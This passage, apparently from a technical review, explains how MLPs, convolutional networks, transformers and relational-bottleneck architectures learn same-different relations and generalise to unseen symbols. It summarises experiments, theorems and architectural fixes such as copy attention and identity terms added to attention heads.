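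In the hardest task, the network sees two pairs of symbols and decides whether they have the same relation. The answer is yes for AABB, where the symbols in each pair match, and for ABCD, where neither pair matches, but no for AABC and ABCC. The psychologist David Premack had suggested that this kind of reasoning requires language. An MLP learned it without language, though it needed far more examples than the dozens or hundreds that people typically receive in similar experiments. Pretraining the vectors roughly halved the number of examples needed by the MLP with two hidden layers, to a little over 10,000.

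Geiger and colleagues reduced the number further by using one network three times. They trained an MLP on simple equality and wrote h(a, b) for its hidden values on the pair (a, b). For the harder task they computed

h₁ = h(a, b), h₂ = h(c, d) and h₃ = h(h₁, h₂)

and read the answer from h₃ with the original output weights. This network was above chance before it had trained on a single example of the harder task. It was then good at recognising that a matching and a mismatched pair have different relations, but poor at recognising that two pairs have the same relation. A likely reason is that the hidden values depend on the symbols as well as on whether they match, so AB and CD give different hidden values even though both pairs are mismatched. More training largely fixed this. The researchers connected the three copies by hand and acknowledged that they had no account of how a learner would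 discover this arrangement.

### Matching points and finding the odd one out

Tong and Pehlevan (2024) adapted three tasks from psychology in which the inputs are points in a plane. They drew new points for every example, so there is no alphabet and no unseen symbol in the strict sense. With up to about a million training examples and so few dimensions, most test inputs lie close to some training input. The tests in which the researchers changed the arrangement of the points are therefore more informative about relations.

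In the match-to-sample task, the network receives five points evenly spaced on a randomly rotated circle, plus a sixth point, the query. It has to pick which of the five is closest to the query. MLPs reached a given level of performance with much less computation than transformers. When the radius of the circle changed, the MLP still did well and the transformer quickly got worse. If the query moves outwards with the circle, a ReLU network with small biases needs to learn almost nothing extra to handle the change, because doubling all its inputs roughly doubles all its outputs, and the largest output stays the largest.

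Changing the order of the points was much harder. In one version of training, the five points always came in clockwise order. Every model trained this way did badly when the points came in random order. That included an MLP that received only the dot products between the query and each of the five points:

rᵢ = x_q · xᵢ

A single layer of weights turned these five numbers into five scores. The closest point has the largest dot product, so weights that passed each dot product through would solve the task in any order, but training did not produce such weights.

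Tong and Pehlevan do not explain this failure, but the geometry of the circle suggests a reason. Number the points from 0 to 4 in clockwise order and suppose that the query coincides with point 0. The dot products are then

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) in clockwise order

(1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81) in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3

For any position of the query, the clockwise list is a mixture of two fixed patterns, cos(2πi/5) and sin(2πi/5), so the training inputs span only two of the five available dimensions. The second list is at right angles to both patterns, so SGD would not change the network's response to it. An MLP has the same problem with a new letter in an orthonormal code. Tong and Pehlevan used a version of Adam, whose steps can leave those two dimensions, so the argument is only approximate for their network. Still, it shows that supplying the right comparisons isn't enough if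 the training data fit a narrower rule as well as the general one.

In the other two tasks, the network must pick the odd one out of six points. In the sphere version, all six points are drawn from a Gaussian cloud, and one is then moved by a distance of 5. MLPs again needed much less computation than transformers, and they still picked the right point when it was moved further away. But a network can solve this version by choosing the point furthest from the centre, so it doesn't have to learn anything more abstract than distance.

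In the line version, the points lie along a randomly oriented line and one of them is shifted sideways. For small shifts, the odd point is often not the furthest from the centre, so the shortcut of picking the furthest point fails. Ordinary MLPs did slightly better than transformers. An MLP with a single layer on top of the dot products failed at small shifts, but adding two more hidden layers fixed this. All three comparisons used an unlimited supply of new examples. Tong and Pehlevan say this favours MLPs, and they expect transformers to do better when data are scarce.

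### Convolutional networks and pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues left open what happens when a network has to compare different pictures of the same object. Even exact copies are harder to compare in an image than as two separate vectors, because the network first has to find them. Matthew Ricci, who studied the problem at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that sameness was a good test because it has nothing to do with an image's particular features.

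Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 yes-or-no problems about simple closed curves. They trained nine convolutional networks with fully connected final layers on each problem and kept the best result. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. On the hardest problem, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples, while people in an earlier study had needed about six examples.

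The 23 problems differ in many ways, so Ricci and colleagues built a more controlled test called PSVRT. Each image contains small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. The same images are used for two tasks. One is to judge whether the patterns are identical, and the other is to judge whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. Networks learned the arrangement task almost immediately. On the sameness task, more than half of the runs with images wider than 60 pixels never rose above chance during training on 20 million images.

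Larger patterns did not hurt performance, even though they allow many more possible items. Ricci and colleagues therefore suggested that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region, so that identical patterns cancel. These are the image version of a hidden unit with antiparallel weights. But each template fits only one relative position of the two items. For patterns 4 pixels wide, there are about 12,700 relative positions in an image 60 pixels wide and about 124,600 in one 180 pixels wide.

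If that is right, the networks could compare two patterns but could not learn to do so at every relative position. The experiment measured how easily the networks fitted the data, not whether they could handle unseen symbols. Ricci and colleagues also mentioned follow-up work in which networks failed to transfer what they had learned about sameness to new objects, even after training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

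Later work showed that the failures on familiar kinds of shape were not a general limit of convolutional networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reported that standard feed-forward networks can do well on the same-different problems. The review *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) describes how networks that received the two items separately solved PSVRT, which supports the view that finding and aligning the items is the main difficulty. The published version of the review describes larger networks that exceeded 95% accuracy on four of the same-different problems, including the mirror-image one. These networks were trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on 400,000 images of the new problems. The test images were new but contained the same kinds of shape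 as the training images.

### Images in an ordinary MLP

In 2025 Tong and Pehlevan gave images to the same kind of MLP they had used for random vectors, with one hidden layer and no convolution. They compared rich and lazy training on three tasks.

Their version of PSVRT used patterns of 5 by 5 pixels and tested the network on patterns that were not in the training set. Richly trained networks needed fewer training patterns than lazy ones and classified new patterns perfectly whatever the size of the image, while lazier networks got worse as it grew. The task was easier than the original in one important respect, since each pattern had to fill one of 25 fixed squares. Two patterns can then occupy only 300 pairs of squares, few enough for an MLP to learn a separate comparison for each pair.

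A new pattern is also less new than an unseen letter in a one-hot code. Its pixels have all been on and off in training, so the weights from those pixels have moved from their starting values. The pixels act as a distributed code that all squares share, as with a shared embedding. A network could also score well by comparing only the number of black pixels in each square. If each pixel is black half the time, two different patterns have equal numbers of black pixels in only 11% of cases, so this comparison would give the right answer 94% of the time on a balanced test. The perfect scores show that richly trained networks use more than these counts, but a score in the low nineties would not show this.

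The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five squares joined along their edges. Two shapes count as the same if one is a rotation of the other, so the network cannot match them pixel by pixel. There are only 18 shapes, and the researchers held some out for testing. Richly trained networks again needed fewer training shapes and did well on the new ones, although their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images. Earlier researchers had found that an MLP stayed at chance on a pentomino task unless they guided it through easier stages. Tong and Pehlevan found that rich training made this guidance unnecessary.

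A shortcut is harder to exclude here, because a network could compare only the smallest rectangles around the two pentominoes. These rectangles measure 1 by 5, 2 by 4, 2 by 3 or 3 by 3 squares. Averaged over all 18 shapes, a network using this shortcut would get every matching pair right and about 70% of the mismatched ones, for an overall accuracy of 85%. Accuracy on held-out shapes therefore has to be well above 85% to be strong evidence that a network compares the whole shapes.

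The third task used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network had to decide whether two different photographs showed the same class, and it was tested on classes absent from its training. The researchers wanted to separate judging sameness from learning visual features, so they gave the MLP features from VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They point out that ImageNet and CIFAR-100 contain different images, but the two collections share many categories, including leopards and tractors, so VGG-19 had probably learned to recognise many of the "unseen" classes. Two photographs of one class also tend to have similar colours and backgrounds. The task therefore tests whether an MLP can compare good visual features, but it is a weak test of whether the MLP can handle something entirely new.

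Richer training usually helped on CIFAR-100 as well, but the richest setting did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that these networks overfitted the limited number of images and classes. If so, the overfitting must have begun early, because they again report the best test accuracy, which a late decline would not lower. Richness made little difference when the features came from early or late layers of VGG-19. In all three image tasks, the richly trained networks developed weights resembling the parallel and antiparallel ones from the simpler task, so the same mechanism may be at work even where more richness stops helping.

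### New kinds of shape and meta-learning

A harder test for images is to train on some kinds of shape and test on another kind. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers created nine sets of images for this test, with shapes such as arrows, irregular polygons and randomly coloured figures. They found that even large convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet did much worse when the new shapes were very different from the training shapes.

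Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, got better results from smaller networks by changing the training method. They used meta-learning, which chooses starting weights from which a network can learn quickly. Training consists of short episodes, each with one kind of shape. An episode has a support set of 4 to 10 labelled images and a query set of three more. A copy of the network first takes a step on the support set,

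φ = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

where θ stands for the shared starting weights and α for the step size. The method then changes θ so as to lower L_query(φ), the loss of the adjusted copy on the query set. Memorising the support images does not help with the query images, so this should favour weights that respond to sameness itself.

Gupta and colleagues first trained and tested on all ten kinds of shape, the nine newer ones and the original curves. With ordinary training, their networks were mostly at chance. With meta-learning on the same images, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect, though one with two layers was still at chance on most kinds. They then left one kind of shape at a time out of training and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven of the ten kinds and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but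 the network was still above chance on them, unlike Puebla and Bowers's much larger networks.

The gain from meta-learning is hard to measure exactly. The networks with ordinary training failed even on familiar kinds of shape, so they had no relation to transfer. The training set had roughly 100,000 images, and other researchers have trained convolutional networks successfully with more. The step sizes also differed, with 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for the updates to θ. In addition, each test episode starts with a support set, so the network can adjust to a few labelled examples of the new shapes before it answers. That is closer to learning from a handful of examples than to judging YY and YZ with no examples.

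Meta-learning would not help an MLP with one-hot inputs apply a relation to unseen symbols. The step on the support set and the update to θ both use gradients, so training is still equivariant to reordering the inputs. If Y and Z appear in no support or query set before the test question, the network's scores for YY and YZ still have the same distribution.

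## Architectures that compare their inputs

Meta-learning changes how a network trains but leaves the unseen symbols of a one-hot code interchangeable. A different design can remove this symmetry by computing how similar the inputs are to one another. AA and CC can then produce the same internal values even though they share no symbol.

### Two tables of similarities

A string can be written as a matrix with one row per slot, where each row is the one-hot code of the symbol in that slot. A very wide, lazily trained MLP compares two strings, with matrices X and Y, only by the number of slots in which they agree, which is the sum of the diagonal of XYᵀ. It therefore cannot distinguish CC from CD if neither C nor D appeared in training.

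The relation is visible in a different table, XXᵀ, which compares the slots of one string with each other. Its entry for slots i and j is 1 if they hold the same symbol and 0 if they don't:

XXᵀ = [ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ] for AA and CC

XXᵀ = [ 1, 0 ; 0, 1 ] for AB and CD

Renaming the symbols multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, which has no effect on the table, because (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Transformers access this table through attention. An attention head gives each pair of slots a score zᵢ·Mzⱼ, where zᵢ is the vector in slot i and M is a weight matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the slots' vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix.

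Even an untrained attention head responds to whether two symbols match. In the infinitely wide transformer that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse, each head in effect adds a random score for the symbol to a random score for the slot. For example, one head might give A, B, C and D the scores 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the two slots the scores 0.3 and −0.3.

| String | Total scores | Attention weights |
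|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.3, 1.7 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| BB | −0.7, −1.3 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| AB | 2.3, −1.3 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| BA | −0.7, 1.7 | 0.08, 0.92 |
| CC | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| CD | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.83, 0.17 |

When both slots hold the same symbol, its score raises both totals equally and cancels in the softmax. AA, BB and CC therefore divide the head's attention in exactly the same way, while mismatched pairs divide it in ways that depend on their symbols. For strings with no symbol in common, the attention layer's similarity is proportional to the average overlap of their attention weights over all random heads. Matching pairs overlap more with each other than with mismatched pairs, so CC and CD no longer have the same similarities to the training set. (The example leaves out an end marker that the proof adds to every string.)

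### The theorem for transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues turned this difference into a guarantee. Their transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and its width and embedding length go to infinity. SGD with weight decay and very small steps trains only the last layer, and all the other weights keep their random starting values. The theorem also requires that

- the task has finitely many templates with numerical labels, all ending in the same marker;
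- no string matches two templates;
- the nonlinear function is a cosine, and the network's settings avoid a negligible set of exceptional values.

The templates αβ and Aβ would break the rule about matching, because AB fits both.

The guarantee depends on the number of training examples n and on a measure of diversity, ρ. For each template, find the symbol most likely to turn up in place of a wildcard. Then ρ is 1 divided by the largest of these probabilities. For any string x that matches a template z, whether or not its symbols occurred in training,

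|f̂(x) − f\*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the task and the network's settings but not on n or ρ.

In the same-different task with m equally likely symbols, a given symbol appears in a mismatched pair with probability 2/m, so ρ = m/2. Quadrupling the number of symbols halves the part of the error bound that depends on ρ. If training uses only A and B, ρ is 1 and the bound never falls below C, however many examples there are. Adding examples can lower the bound only to a limit set by ρ, unless they include new symbols.

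The proof shows that, with diverse data, a new string has nearly the same list of similarities as the training strings from its template, so its prediction is close to their average label. An MLP with a shared embedding would still fail in this infinitely wide setting, so the success is due to attention. But C could be very large, so the theorem doesn't show how much data a real transformer needs.

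### Data needs and a one-parameter change

Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer transformers with Adam to classify short programs by what they print. The test programs had new variable names. Test loss fell as the training set grew, but good results required a lot of data for a task with only two templates. Each training set of n programs drew its variable names from an alphabet of n symbols, so we can't separate the effect of more examples from that of more symbols.

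In related experiments, longer templates and more wildcards made tasks harder. Ordinary symbols in the templates made them easier, presumably because a familiar symbol can reveal the label. Training only the last layer, as in the theorem, also worked but took more examples and more passes through the data. Larger starting weights in the attention layer helped. The two-slot example suggests this is because the softmax is almost linear when a head's scores are tiny, and the differences between matching and mismatched pairs then nearly cancel when averaged over many heads.

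The proof also suggested a way to reduce the amount of data. Adding one trainable number a to each head changes M to M + aI, where I is the identity matrix, so the score for two slots becomes

zᵢ·Mzⱼ + a zᵢ·zⱼ

If different symbols have nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, the extra term is close to a when the symbols match and close to 0 when they don't. Because a is the same for all symbols, any change to it from training on A and B also applies to C and D. On several template tasks, adding this term reduced the amount of data needed by about a factor of ten.

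An MLP could use the same information if it received the entries of XXᵀ as additional inputs, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that this helps, as measured by their kernel criterion. In the four-symbol example, it adds an entry that is 1 for AA, BB and CC and 0 for AB, BA and CD. Swapping C and D in slot 2 now changes this entry as well as the two interchangeable coordinates, so the proof of failure no longer applies. However, the added entry already gives the answer to the same-different task.

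### Copying an unseen symbol

Transformers have more trouble when the answer is itself an unseen symbol, even if they only have to copy it from the input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied an attention layer that uses the same vector E_i for symbol i in the input and the output. With a single input symbol, all attention goes to that symbol, and the score for answering j is

sᵢⱼ = E_i·VE_j

where V combines the heads' output matrices. Training on A mainly adds a multiple of E_A E_Aᵀ to V, which changes the score for copying D by a multiple of (E_A·E_D)². For random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, this is about 1/d on average. As d grows, learning to copy A therefore does less and less for D, just as an MLP learns nothing about a new letter whose code is perpendicular to the old ones.

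The theorem shows only that the rate at which test loss on an unseen symbol improves at the start of training goes to zero as d goes to infinity, which does not rule out later progress. In experiments with full training, however, copying also got worse as the embedding dimension grew.

Changing V to V + bI in each head, where b is another trainable number, fixes this. The change adds b E_i·E_j to the score for answering j, which is about b for the correct symbol and about 0 for the others. Training on familiar symbols raises b, and the larger b also applies to unseen symbols. Unlike an ordinary skip connection, which passes on everything, this change lets the attention weights control how much of each input symbol passes through.

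Lazić and colleagues found that the repair is not enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols, because the vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical during training. They trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B", with 150 to 9,600 symbols in training and 100 more kept for testing. Their models used a variant of the repair called copy attention, in which separate heads add the original input vectors to the final layer.

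Without copy attention, the standard model failed when even one symbol was new. With copy attention, models trained on 600 or more symbols learned to handle one new symbol, but only the model trained on 9,600 kept that ability as training continued. Copy attention failed at every vocabulary size when all the symbols in a problem were new. Freezing the vectors at their random starting values prevented the collapse. All the models then generalised to new symbols, and those with copy attention were more accurate.

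Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked when the models had copy attention, enough different symbols, or both. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) had reported that resetting preserves a transformer's ability to use unseen tokens, and that resetting only early in training also lets it memorise facts about common ones. In the logic problems, early resetting failed without copy attention, because accuracy fell sharply once the resets stopped. With copy attention, it worked for all but the smallest vocabulary, although the vectors of unseen tokens again became very similar. So the outputs can stay distinguishable even when these vectors partly collapse together, if attention picks out the right input sharply enough.

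### Relational bottlenecks

A transformer can use similarities between its inputs, but it also passes on information about the inputs themselves. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review designs that discard this information. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations between objects reach the later stages of a network. If R is the set of relations between all pairs of objects in an input X, a task with answer Y is relational when

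I(R; Y) = I(X; Y)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. In such a task, replacing the objects with their relations loses nothing that matters for the answer.

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg et al., 2022) introduced CoRelNet, the simplest of these designs. CoRelNet turns each object into a vector, computes the inner products of all the vectors, applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table, and gives only this table to an MLP. With orthonormal codes, each row is (0.5, 0.5) for any matching pair, and the rows are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73) for any mismatched pair. The MLP receives the same input for CC as for AA, so a network that classifies AA correctly must also classify CC correctly. This works even with one-hot codes, where an ordinary MLP fails.

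*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020) introduced an earlier design, the ESBN, which reads objects one at a time. Its memory pairs each object's vector with an abstract vector from a separate controller, which never receives the object's vector. When a new object arrives, the network compares it with the stored objects and retrieves the abstract vectors of those it resembles. In a test on patterns such as ABA with 100 possible objects, most rival networks did well when all the objects had appeared in training, but only the ESBN generalised well when training left out 95 of them.

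When the inputs are images, a network may encode an unfamiliar object as a vector that is a poor basis for comparison. Kerg and colleagues trained networks on coloured shapes made of five squares and tested them on shapes made of six. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
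| Does the top object match exactly one of three below? | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| Do the colours match, and do the shapes match? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |

The transformer, which has no bottleneck, did as well as CoRelNet on simple sameness. CoRelNet's advantage was greatest when the network had to compare patterns of matches. The ESBN's low scores show that isolating the objects is not enough. Both bottlenecked networks did badly when they had to judge colour and shape separately, probably because they compute only one similarity for each pair of objects.

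The Abstractor, a version of the transformer with a bottleneck, avoids this restriction by using several attention heads. Each head computes similarities between the objects and uses them to average a separate set of learned vectors, which carry no information about what the objects are. Each head also transforms the two objects in a comparison differently, so it can represent "greater than" as well as "same".

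A strict bottleneck fails when the label depends on which symbol appears. If the templates are Aα with label +1 and Bα with label −1, the strings AC and BC have the same table of similarities under an orthonormal code, so no network that receives only this table can tell them apart. An ordinary MLP can learn the task from the familiar symbols A and B.

### Shared weights for Marcus's tasks

Networks can also solve Marcus's problems without computing inner products. The convolutional network of Mitchell and Bowers, for example, copies odd numbers because it shares weights between positions.

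The infants' task needs a different kind of sharing, because the test contains new words, not familiar digits in new positions. Mitchell and Bowers arranged the one-hot codes of each three-word sequence as a grid, with a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each position. In "wo fe wo", the row for "wo" is 1 0 1 and the row for "fe" is 0 1 0. The network applies the same two filters to every row and keeps the highest value that each filter produces. Suitable filters are (1, 0, 1) for ABA and (0, 1, 1) for ABB:

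| Sequence | Highest value for the ABA filter | Highest value for the ABB filter |
|---|---|---|
| wo fe wo | 2 | 1 |
| wo fe fe | 1 | 2 |

After training on 32 sequences of other words, this network classified all the sequences of new words correctly in 100 runs. The same network with separate weights for each word averaged 45%, close to chance. The test had only four sequences, but the perfect score follows from the design, because exchanging one word for another only reorders the rows and the output depends only on the pattern.

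The designers had to know which symmetry the task required. Sharing weights between positions solves the copying task, and sharing them between words solves the pattern task. The grid also places the three inputs for "wo" in one row, which encodes that they stand for the same word. An ordinary MLP with one-hot inputs lacks this information.

### Arbitrary symbols in language models

Large language models have learned some comparisons of this kind without a designer choosing them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the open language model Llama3-70B two sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB and asked it to complete a third. The model was right 95% of the time on tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary.

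Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within each example and record whether the last one has role A or B. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the token that has this role in the unfinished sequence. To locate the heads, they built pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles, and moved internal activity from one prompt to the other. They describe the early heads as a learned form of the Abstractor's attention.

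*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a four-layer transformer trained on tokens with no fixed meaning. Each training sequence reassigns 16 tokens to the elements of small algebraic groups and lists facts such as "kb = i". The transformer learned to complete new facts with nearly perfect accuracy once it had seen enough earlier ones in the sequence, and it also succeeded on groups it had not trained on. One attention head did most of the copying. It found an earlier fact with the same two elements, in either order, and made that fact's answer a more likely output.

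The model could also answer when there was nothing to copy. From "dc = c" it could infer that d leaves other elements unchanged, and it could rule out answers that earlier facts had already used. It was much weaker at chaining facts, reaching about 60% accuracy on problems designed to test this. Todd and colleagues found several methods based on relations between tokens, but no complete set of algebraic rules.

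Both experiments used familiar tokens in new roles, as most studies of language models do. Their success is strong evidence that training can produce comparisons that apply to many tokens, but it doesn't show that these comparisons work for a token whose vector has never been trained. The logic problems with unseen tokens suggest that the comparisons often fail in that case.

### Building comparison in or leaving it to data

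The main argument for building comparison into a network is that the network then needs less training data. Webb and colleagues report that the ESBN can learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples, and that young children typically need fewer than 20, while standard networks need thousands. They accept that large language models can reason abstractly, but point out that these models train on far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime. A built-in comparison can also guarantee transfer to new symbols, as CoRelNet does with orthonormal codes, whereas transfer has to be tested when the comparison is learned.

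A richly trained MLP can learn sameness from a handful of symbols, but it needs far more data to learn whether two pairs have the same relation, so building in comparison can save more data on the second task.

Tong and Pehlevan argue for letting models learn to compare inputs from data instead of building comparison into the architecture. They cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods tend to overtake specialised ones as computing power and data grow. A bottleneck helps when its relations suit the task but can hurt performance when they don't, as in their task with points along a line. They still expect built-in structure to help when data are scarce.

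Li and Webb provide evidence for this view. When they replaced the inner products in a transformer's attention with a small MLP, editing the model's internal record of the pattern still changed its answer to match the edit about 90% of the time. Variety in the training data mattered much more than the inner products. In standard transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000, the edits almost never worked after training on 200 different prompts but always worked with 100,000 or more. With 100 tokens, raising the number of patterns from two to ten increased the edits' success rate from 5% to 95%. A plain MLP also learned the task, but in about 40,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

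These results favour letting a network learn from data how to compare its inputs, rather than building the comparison into the architecture, when the training data are varied and include every token. They do not favour this when the symbols are unseen in training and nothing in the architecture links the input slots.

The trainable numbers a and b are a compromise, because they make comparison and copying easier without blocking other information. Adding them to GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters, introduced 288 more. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained the model from scratch on Wikipedia text, the additions lowered its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. They also found that some heads of the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 had already learned weights resembling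 the added identity matrix, which may be why it learned a new template task better than a GPT-2 with random starting weights.
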